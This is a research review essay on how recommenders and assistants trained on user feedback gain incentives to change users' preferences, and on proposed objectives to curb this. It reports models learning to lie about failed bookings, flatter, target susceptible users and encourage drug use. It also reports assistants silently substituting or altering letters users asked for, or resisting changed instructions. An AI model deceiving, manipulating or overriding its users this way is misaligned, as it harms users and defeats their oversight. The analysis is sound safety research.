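Most recommender systems in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote were also myopic. A myopic system would not convert Bob, because doing so loses 100 points now and brings gains only later. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when he started using the system, it would keep showing them to him. It can also influence people whenever doing so gains points immediately.

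### Planning further ahead

Changing the horizon affects influence in three ways. First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If talking someone out of a career takes ten conversations, a system scored over only five conversations in training cannot learn to do it.

A longer horizon also gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial losses, as happens with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this for real-time reward, in situations with two preference states, no element of chance, and an action that moves the person permanently from one state to the other. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

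The reasoning is that influencing someone loses points once, while the gain recurs. If the influence loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step, the system makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon must be in practice, or that a real system would find the best policy.

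The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can discourage influence by counting its later harms. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which attracts users at first but makes them disillusioned with the service. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user gives a sound news story 2 points and clickbait 3, but gives everything 1 point after seeing one piece of clickbait. A myopic system would choose clickbait. Over five steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, while five sound stories earn 10. The system could still gain a point by showing clickbait at the last step, when losing the user's trust can no longer reduce later points. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons.

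Changing the planning horizon to remove one kind of influence can introduce another. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also discover how to make people addicted. There may also be no single safe threshold. In another of the paper's examples, influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone gains 1 point per step. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

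Developers may not know how far ahead their system is effectively planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It chose one video at a time, but the viewing time it predicted depended on what it would recommend next. Each time developers use such a system, collect new data and retrain it, they in effect repeat two steps of a standard reinforcement learning procedure, estimating the long-term value of each choice under the current policy and then switching to the choices with the highest estimates. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate predictions and a stable environment, this would eventually produce the same policy as deliberate long-term planning. Real recommenders don't fully meet either condition, so how closely they approach that policy is unknown.

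### When learners act on the incentive

All of this concerns the best policies, which a real system may never find. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score, *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. The definition Carroll and colleagues use concerns incentives that are present.

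Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted learners would stay short-sighted. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating reduced its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the current round's score, so the agents should have refused to cooperate. With the simplest training method, they almost always refused.

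The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward stayed the same. Learners that had cooperated earlier were benefiting from it by the time the outer loop compared scores, so it tended to copy them. Even without an outer loop, a common algorithm called Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

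Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing users a topic always made them more interested in it. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The experiment shows that a developer can increase a system's influence on users by changing the training procedure while keeping the objective the same. It can't show how easily news changes real people's interests, since the researchers built that effect in.

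Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users gave good ratings to bad behaviour, such as encouraging them to take drugs or telling them a booking had succeeded when they couldn't see that it had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use and lie about bookings.

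Most of this exploited desires or ignorance the simulated users already had, but two results come closer to changing what people want. In one set of conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate the assistant's later messages more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This resembles Bob's conversion, although the researchers concede that the set-up is unrealistic.

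The other result came from a safeguard in which the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A user who no longer wants to travel has less reason to complain about a failed booking.

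The model could also single out susceptible users. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from cues about their character and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, did not get worse.

The conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. The experiments support the claim that models can learn to act on an incentive to influence people, but they don't test the prediction that longer horizons strengthen that incentive.

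### Assistants trained on real users' reactions

Companies have since trained assistants on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the "Love" reactions that people can add to its chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then used its scores, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a Llama model.

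Han and colleagues tested the results by randomly assigning users to different versions of the model. Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent when the new score had a small weight in training and by 28 per cent when it had a larger one. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. They also warn that too much weight on these reactions can lead a model to add sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use the reaction to end a conversation warmly.

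Because the assignment was random, the new training must have caused the extra reactions, but this doesn't show that it changed anyone's preferences. Users may have liked a cheerful chatbot all along, or a few weeks of cheerfulness may have led them to expect it. Han and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

In a better-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI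 released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This remedy works for clickbait, and it should work for flattery if users eventually tire of it. But if an assistant could make its users enjoy flattery, the theorem about longer horizons suggests that this remedy could strengthen the incentive to do so.

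Errors in reward models may also explain some of the flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as flattery, wordiness and vagueness had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's, meaning that people slightly disliked them. A more accurate reward model would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to influence people. A reward model that perfectly predicted the scores Bob would give as a conspiracy theorist would still reward the system for turning him into one.

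Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave higher scores to responses that were more likely to disempower users. They also found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower users seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why. The people who gave ratings may have changed, for example, or users may have come to trust AI more.

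Some researchers expect personalisation to increase the risk. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individuals, but warns that such systems might gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically useful directions, which it calls "preference laundering". The warning is plausible, given how easily the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to treat susceptible users differently, but the 2026 paper doesn't measure whether this laundering happens.

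There is good evidence that training on users' reactions changes how assistants behave, but these studies of deployed assistants did not measure whether it changes what users want. A company could find out by extending a test like Meta's for a few months, then moving everyone to the same plain version of the chatbot. If people who had used the cheerful version then rated the plain one lower than everyone else did, using the cheerful version had probably changed their standards. The difference might fade within days as they got used to the plain version, so the company would have to keep measuring for a while.

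## Holding an assistant to a person's earlier preferences

Real-time and final reward favour converting Bob because both count the scores he gives after he is converted. An obvious remedy is to score everything by his prior preferences, those he had before the assistant began to influence him. A system trained this way would gain no reward from Bob's later enthusiasm for conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues call this objective *initial reward*:

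$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_{\text{start}}}(t)$$

This approach scores each step by the preferences the person started with. By Bob's natural scores, converting him earns −1,000 over ten steps, while leaving him alone earns 100. Under real-time reward, converting him earned 800. A longer horizon now counts against converting him.

The proposal also requires only a record of what the person wanted at the start, not a theory of which influences are acceptable. It would protect Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food before it learned to soothe her worries. It is also practical, since a developer could question a user at length, train a reward model on the answers, and then train the assistant against that model over long simulated conversations. According to Carroll and colleagues, this would come close to initial reward.

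Initial reward scores a system by the person's initial preferences, so the system can't raise its score by changing the standard. But it could still raise its score by changing the person's later preferences, because those affect what the person does, and the score depends on what the person does.

### Keeping people as they were

A person's earlier preferences are not always worth protecting. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, the best policy under initial reward is to keep showing them to him. If he then happened to stop believing them, the best policy would be to convert him back, against his wishes at the time. This is lock-in, which means holding a person to earlier preferences that they would otherwise have revised. Retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences may not fix this, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

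Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If developers train the chatbot to maximise long-term reward according to those preferences, it will probably encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them.

A system can also gain by preventing a change in preferences. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a robot and a human player make soup together. The player cares about the game's score and also about which job they do, putting onions in pots or carrying plates. Doing a job makes the player like it more. Suppose the player starts by caring only about plates, wanders across the kitchen, and could easily drop an onion into a pot on the way back. That one onion would move their preferences halfway towards onions. They would then carry fewer plates, the only job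 their original preferences reward. Under initial reward, the robot does best by blocking the player's way to the pot, even if the onion would have helped the team.

Ana could be in the same position after a few years of pottery. Suppose she gets a new assistant, which records her love of pottery as her prior preference. If a friend invites her to a choir concert, the assistant might score better by leaving the concert off her calendar.

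### The reluctant poet

A system that serves only someone's original preferences may still change those preferences, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he lives as a poet, he comes to dislike it.

Initial reward keeps scoring Derek's life by his old ambition, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Doing so destroys the preference the assistant is serving. By the definition in the previous section, the objective creates an incentive to influence him, even though it gives no weight to what he comes to want.

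A less plausible example shows the mechanism more clearly. Someone drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and scores this situation at −1. They always fall one unit short of their target, so the assistant can get them to drink two only by making them want three, which it does by frightening them about dehydration. The result is perfect by their original preferences, but it scores −5 by their new ones because they now miss a higher target and worry about it.

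Initial reward also puts no limit on how unhappy someone can become, because it doesn't count their later dissatisfaction. Derek scores each step of life as a poet at −10, so a hundred steps add up to −1,000. If he scored each step at −10,000, the best policy under initial reward would be the same.

A defender of the proposal could reply that Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so his unhappiness does not show that the assistant failed him. This is a fair point about the first few bad months. But a friend who had talked Derek into poetry would presumably stop encouraging him after years of misery, while an assistant that followed this objective would continue.

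One partial fix is to have the assistant plan again at each step, using the preferences the person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues found that the assistant would still push Derek into poetry at first, but would stop once he disliked it. The fix helps Bob less. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps him one, because his preferences at each step favour more conspiracy theories.

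### When there is no earlier ranking

All these people start with preferences we can use to score what happens to them. In versions B and C, Ana starts with no such preferences about her evenings. The formula doesn't show this, because the methods that learn people's preferences produce a number for pottery and a number for the choir even if she has no ranking of the two.

If Ana's starting scores for the classes are equal, initial reward never gives the assistant a basis for choosing between them. After a term of pottery in version C, she rates pottery 8 and the choir 3. But initial reward still uses her starting scores, so moving her to the choir the next term would not lower it. Her initial lack of a preference still counts after she has formed one, just as Derek's earlier ambition continued to count for him.

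The developer could ask Ana at the start, but asking might create the preference, and a differently worded question might create the opposite one. Friends ask each other such questions all the time without harm, because nobody treats the answers as final. Under initial reward, though, a remark from Ana's first week in the city would determine how she spent her Tuesdays for as long as she used the assistant.

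### A record that lags behind the person

Most assistants with memory don't freeze their users' preferences on the first day. They keep a record and update it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens if this record lags behind the user and the assistant pulls the user back towards it. Their model has three main quantities: *V*, the user's values; *M*, the assistant's record of those values; and *E*, the values that would best suit the user's surroundings. For a single user, the equations are

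$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V)$$

$$\dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

A dot stands for a rate of change. In the first equation, the assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength α, while experience pulls the user towards *E* with strength *w*. In the second, the record moves towards the user's current values at rate λ.

Now suppose that the surroundings change at a constant speed *v*. After a while, the user and the record also move at speed *v*, each a fixed distance behind. The second equation then gives *v* = λ(*V* − *M*), so the user stays ahead of the record by *v*/λ. Putting this into the first equation gives

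$$v = -\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} + w(E - V), \quad \text{so} \quad E - V = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

With λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, which are the default settings in the paper's simulations, the distances are:

| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | User behind surroundings | Record behind user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI influence) | 20*v* | 10*v* |
| 0.1 | 40*v* | 10*v* |
| 0.5 | 120*v* | 10*v* |

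A lag of 20*v* means the user holds the values that suited the world 20 steps ago. With the strongest pull in the table, the user's values are 120 steps out of date.

The last column doesn't change because the gap between user and record doesn't depend on α. The assistant pulls the user back, and the record, which follows the user, falls back by the same amount. If the assistant's maker checked how well the record matched the user, it would get the same result in all three rows and miss the harm. Users might miss it too. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record fits them badly, so here they would keep using it just as much. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and add that a flattering assistant could make the remaining gap harder to notice.

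If λ is zero, the assistant never updates its record, which is the closest the model comes to initial reward. With α at 0.1, the user's values then move at a third of the speed of the surroundings, so the lag grows without limit. But the gap between the user and the record also grows, so people would have a chance to notice. A record that updates slowly could be harder to detect than one that never updates.

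Sudden change has a similar effect. In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues moved the best values abruptly at step 30 and followed two populations to step 150. The population with α at 0.1 soon recovered, but the one with α at 0.5 stayed far from the new values and kept using its assistants heavily. The paper describes this second population as trapped, but the two equations suggest that it was recovering slowly. At the default settings, the remaining distance shrinks by nearly two-thirds about every 45 steps in the first population and about every 130 steps in the second. Because a person's life is limited, a slow enough recovery may still be as bad for them as no recovery.

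### What the model assumes

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" but acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard and that α could be seen as a kind of AI influence. They reason that an assistant that acts consistently on its record of someone's values will earn that person's trust, and so gain influence over them. But an assistant can act on someone's values without influencing those values. If it followed its record faithfully when booking a restaurant and didn't affect what the user values, α would be zero. The model therefore shows that pulling people towards their earlier preferences can be harmful, but not that serving their recorded preferences must be.

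Tomašev and colleagues also assume that the assistant pulls people back towards their own earlier views. They cite good evidence that AI can move people's opinions, but it doesn't show movement in that direction. In one study they cite, short conversations with an AI moved people away from their earlier views, weakening their belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average for at least two months. Biased writing assistants tend to move people towards the assistant's position, which could make users more alike without holding any of them to their earlier views. An appendix to the paper adds a pull towards values set by the developer, which seems at least as realistic.

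The model also assumes that a best set of values exists. It defines harm as distance from *E*, and the assistant can only pull the user towards a record that lags further behind than the user does, so a stronger pull necessarily does more harm. The paper proves this as a theorem, but it follows almost directly from the set-up. Tomašev and colleagues concede that surroundings can change for the worse, for instance when human rights protections erode, and that keeping earlier values might then protect people.

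Surroundings can also respond to what people value, as institutions do. Suppose that institutions in the model adapt to people as quickly as people adapt to them. At the default settings, the whole society then changes at half the speed it would if outside forces alone drove it. That fraction falls to a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5. Again, whether the slowdown is bad depends on where the society was heading.

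Readers who doubt that best values exist can use the arithmetic by comparing each row of the table with the first. The assistant adds 20*v* to the lag when α is 0.1 and 100*v* when α is 0.5. These figures measure how far the assistant keeps people from the values they would have reached without it, whether or not those values were better. Even this comparison doesn't help in version C, because Ana was not heading towards either class.

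### How steady earlier preferences are

Holding an assistant to a person's earlier preferences only works if those preferences are reasonably stable when nobody is influencing them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this with moral judgements. They showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes, and asked who should get the only available kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that came up twice in every session.

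People shown the same pair of patients more than once changed their answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They did so less often when nearly every feature favoured one patient and more often when the features conflicted. So an assistant that held someone to a single answer on one of the harder questions would have a fair chance of holding them to an answer they don't usually give.

Much of this looks like wavering rather than a lasting change of view. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple decision rule to each person's answers in each session. The rules agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). If people mostly waver, the remedy is to average many of their answers, and it could be reasonable to hold an assistant to the earlier preference recovered that way.

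For some people, however, the rule kept changing. The researchers trained AI models to predict each person's choices. Depending on the type of model, error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and rules were both unstable than for people whose answers and rules were both stable. Some difference was inevitable, since no fixed rule can predict someone who answers the same question in two ways. But in three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as the number of questions since training grew, which suggests that part of the change was lasting.

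More stable participants tended to rely on fewer features as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have got tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers better represent what they think. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, in which case the later answers do. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Anchoring to earlier preferences assumes the first, but the second seems more likely for people who are still forming a view.

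The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions about strangers, and the study lasted only days. Their tastes in hobbies might be steadier, or might change more over several years. But the study shows that people's preferences can be unsteady even when no AI is trying to influence them.

### Assistants that overrule a change of mind

An assistant can hold people to their earlier preferences even if nobody trained it to. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied what assistants do when a user's new instruction conflicts with the conversation so far. In the main test, six AI models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee named Alex. In some runs the executive defended or wavered over the decision, and in others he came to regret it. He then asked for a message that went against the conversation, such as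 an email offering Alex his job back.

When five of the models received the same requests in a new conversation, they fulfilled all 130. After the ten rounds, the six models delivered the message in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered it in only 4 of 45 runs and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider, while GPT-5.5 delivered it every time. Of the delivered messages, 36 per cent contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies or softer wording.

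The executive never explained why he had changed his mind, so a human colleague might also have asked why. Two of the models resisted reinstating Alex much more than they resisted ruling out his return, which suggests that they were weighing the decision itself as well as holding to the earlier conversation.

Yang then tested how such behaviour affects people. In a role-playing experiment, 360 American adults helped a scripted assistant write a letter in support of a startup they had invested in. When another investor pulled out, they decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. The full text was on the screen, but 45 of the 60 (75 per cent) sent the suspension letter. Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they still meant to cancel. The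 60 were no more likely to say that the assistant had questioned their decision than participants who got the letter they had asked for.

The experiment provides some of the evidence that Tomašev's model lacks. By the end, 70 per cent of the people who got the substituted letter said they wanted to suspend rather than cancel, compared with 43 per cent of those who got the right letter. Suspending was closer to their original support for the startup, so the assistant seems to have pulled some people back towards their earlier position. But many participants weren't firmly committed to cancelling even when they got the right letter, perhaps because the decision was part of a script and the money wasn't real. One session also can't show whether such a pull would build up over months.

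When the assistant openly questioned or opposed the cancellation before writing anything, between 47 and 60 per cent of people sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent of those whose assistant complied. Every letter sent after open resistance cancelled the investment. When the assistant asked permission to give an opinion, only 61 per cent of people sent a letter. Yang concludes that an assistant should treat its picture of the user as provisional, follow the current instruction, and pause to check only when the stakes justify it.

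### Where anchoring still works

Anchoring does little damage if a person's preferences change slowly. In the model, the lag is proportional to *v*, so if nothing is changing, the user eventually catches up however strong the anchor is. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a strong anchor then provides useful consistency. Someone who has avoided pork for religious reasons for thirty years would probably want an assistant to remember this and question an order for a bacon sandwich.

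An assistant can also usefully hold people to explicit commitments. Yang found an online account by a programmer who wanted to learn how to structure a project and had told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. In the experiments, the assistants also held people to an earlier position, but nobody had asked them to. A commitment gives the assistant the person's permission to refuse, which an inference from old conversations can't do. It works best if the person also says how to cancel it, for example by repeating the request the next day. Alice's assistant could then refuse her a burger after a long day but agree if she asked again the next day.

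Frequent updating helps in the remaining cases. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the user's lag from 120*v* to 40*v*. Very fast updating brings it close to 20*v*, the lag without any AI influence. Tomašev and colleagues also propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user is far from the best values. In their simulations, this worked well only if the record updated faster at the same time. Otherwise the record stayed near the old values and later pulled the user back. A real assistant would also have to estimate the best values, and they acknowledge that it would have to rely on indirect signals.

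Faster updating weakens the protection that made prior preferences attractive. If Bob comes to prefer conspiracy theories, a frequently updated record will soon include that preference, whether or not the assistant caused it. The record has to exclude changes the assistant caused, to protect Bob from its influence, but include changes he would have made anyway, to avoid lock-in. Updating faster or slower can't separate the two, because it affects all changes alike. The assistant would need to know what caused each change, and a record of Bob's preferences doesn't contain that information.

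## Limits on influence, and which influence is acceptable

To protect Bob without locking him into his current preferences, an assistant has to treat changes it caused differently from changes he would have made anyway. Some researchers propose estimating how a person would have developed without the assistant, and limiting how far it may cause them to depart from that. Others look at how the assistant changed the person, and would forbid methods such as deception whatever the result.

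### Scoring by the preferences someone would have had

The simplest comparison uses the inaction baseline as the standard for scoring. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *natural shifts reward*:

$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{no action})\, R_\theta(t)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the person would have been in preference state θ at step *t* if the assistant had done nothing. The objective scores the assistant's actions in October using the preferences the person would have had in October without it. This allows for people's preferences to change over time, but doesn't reward the assistant for influencing people to like what it did to them.

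If Bob starts in his natural state, this protects him, because he would have stayed in that state without the system. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would lose his beliefs after one step without the system. The best plan is then to show him one conspiracy theory, which his preferences at that point favour, and stop. But a system that replanned at every step would never stop, because each theory would keep Bob converted and each new plan would begin with another theory.

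The objective does not help Derek, the reluctant poet. Without his assistant he would never have started writing, so he would have kept his ambition. The assistant therefore still pushes him into writing poetry and keeps him writing it.

A stricter version forbids influence altogether. Under the *constrained* objective, the assistant may serve the person's preferences as they are at each moment, but only if those preferences develop just as they would have done without it:

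$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_t}(t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_H \mid \pi) = P(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_H \mid \text{no action})$$

This constraint protects both Bob and Derek, but it also stops Diana's trainer from nudging her off the couch. A tutor would also violate it by getting a child interested in fractions. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues try, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing.

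### Taking away the gain from influence

A less drastic idea is to let people's preferences change but make sure the assistant gains nothing by changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

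Let *Z* stand for the delicate part and let *ā* be some harmless default action, such as doing nothing. The score of an action *a* is then the total reward it would bring if *Z* developed as it would have done under *ā*:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them, while an agent trained on the new score takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there whatever the agent does. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate part but gains nothing by causing them.

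A path-specific objective closes a loophole in initial reward. The kitchen robot in Overcooked blocked the player's way to the onions because this prevented a change in the player's tastes that would have altered how they played and lowered the score. The path-specific objective instead calculates the score using the tastes the player would have had if the robot had taken its default action. Blocking the way has no effect on those tastes, so the robot can't raise the score through them by doing so.

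To use the method, developers need an estimate of how *Z* would have developed. They can simulate a trusted default policy, write down a rule for how *Z* usually changes, or freeze it at its starting value. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built, where showing users a topic always makes them more interested in it. Each version slowed the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

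None of them stopped users' interests from changing. Even a recommender that picked topics at random shifted those interests somewhat, because the researchers had built the simulated users that way. Accurate recommendations shifted them faster, since an accurate system shows people the same topics more often. The recommender no longer had an incentive to change its users, but it still changed them as a side effect of serving them well. Derek's misery is the same kind of side effect, and a path-specific objective would not prevent it either.

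Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that accidental influence be unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they point out that the content a person finds most interesting might happen to radicalise them. It seems very hard to prove that a system is stable, although one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

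The score is also hard to apply in practice. It describes a mixed situation in which the assistant acts but the person's preferences develop as if it had not. Over more than one step, no experiment on real people can measure this without further assumptions, so developers would have to rely on a simulation of the person. They would also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical question. In the recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, because they thought a system may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

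### A penalty for shifting users

Developers could also penalize systems for influencing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed forecasting how a new recommender would change its users before its release. They trained a model on records of what earlier recommenders had shown people and what those people had chosen, then used it to simulate the same users under the new system.

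They then needed to decide which changes to worry about. They didn't try to define good changes. They named two courses they were willing to trust, and penalised departures from both. On one, users keep the preferences they started with. On the other, users develop as they would if the recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. If *r* measures how engaging the chosen item is by a given set of preferences, the recommender maximises the total over all steps of

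$$r_t(u_t) + r_t(u_0) + r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

where *u*ₜ are the user's actual preferences at step *t*, *u*₀ those at the start, and the last those the user would have had under random recommendations. An item scores well only if it would appeal to all three.

The table gives the average totals for simulated users over ten steps. A short-sighted recommender maximises only the current step, and a far-sighted one plans ahead. Small differences in the sums come from rounding.

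| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards a small region of tastes, where they behaved more predictably. The content it showed them had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this.

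The higher sum is expected, because the penalised systems were trained to maximise it. The fall in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28 or about 30 per cent, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company that depends on advertising would probably not consider it slight.

The forecasts were also least accurate where developers would need them most. When the researchers trained the unpenalised far-sighted system on simulated data, their model estimated its sum at 7.17, about twice the true figure of 3.36. The model still ranked that system below the penalised one, but a developer who looked only at the estimate would have overrated the worst recommender.

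The researchers designed the simulated users so that far-sighted systems would gain by shifting their preferences, so the 2022 experiment shows only that the method can work. It also concerns feeds of items, where "no recommender" has at least a rough meaning. An assistant that talks, suggests and books can influence someone in many more ways, and it is less clear what a random version of one would be.

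### What every version of a person would accept

All these methods treat influence as something to remove or reduce, although people often use tutors, therapists and trainers in order to change. In their later paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a test that allows some influence. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every preference state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

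$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\text{no action}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

*EU* is the expected total score according to the preferences in θ. Among the policies that pass, the assistant should pick one that no other passing policy improves on according to some preferences without being worse according to any others.

Under the test, an assistant may encourage Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, to pursue either career. This is allowed because Taylor would rate being stuck as the worst outcome whether undecided, a cook or a teacher. The test doesn't determine which career the assistant should encourage.

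With Bob it permits nothing at all. Suppose that a policy shows him a conspiracy theory in *k* of *H* steps on average. By his natural preferences, each of these steps scores −100 and each of the others +10, so the total is

$$-100k + 10(H - k) = 10H - 110k$$

Doing nothing scores 10*H*, and the policy passes only if *k* is zero. By Bob's converted preferences, each conspiracy theory scores 200 points more than doing nothing, but a gain to one version of Bob can't make up for a loss to another. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so her trainer must also leave her on the couch.

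Kanwal and Tran object that the test would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very cautious, but answer that if anything an assistant does would make someone worse off by that person's own standards, its developers should ask whether to build it. This answer works for a machine that spreads conspiracy theories but not for a personal trainer, and the test can't distinguish between them.

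The test can also be too permissive. Pettigrew's prospective parent ranks parenthood above the child-free life both before and after the change, so nudging them into parenthood passes the test, even though they end up valuing life as a parent far less than they once valued the child-free life they gave up.

### Whether the baseline deserves its authority

The comparisons all give special weight to what would have happened without the assistant. That choice is open to question, because people left alone still pick up preferences from advertisers, friends, employers and chance. Kanwal and Tran accept a no-intervention baseline for limiting manipulation, but not where someone's existing course reflects addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, an assistant that left a gambler's preferences on their natural course would benefit the casino.

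It is also unclear which baseline to use. Researchers who study whether social media amplify certain content need a neutral baseline for comparison. Some use a chronological feed, while others use a different recommender, random posts, or no platform at all. The same system can look harmless or harmful depending on which baseline they choose.

Defenders can say that the baseline defines what the assistant's maker is responsible for, even if the baseline isn't good. A company is responsible for what its product adds to a person's life, but it has no mandate to repair everything else that shaped them. This seems a sound reason to measure the difference an assistant makes and to ask its maker to justify a large one. It is a weaker reason to forbid the difference, since the maker may have a justification, such as that the user asked for help with a gambling problem.

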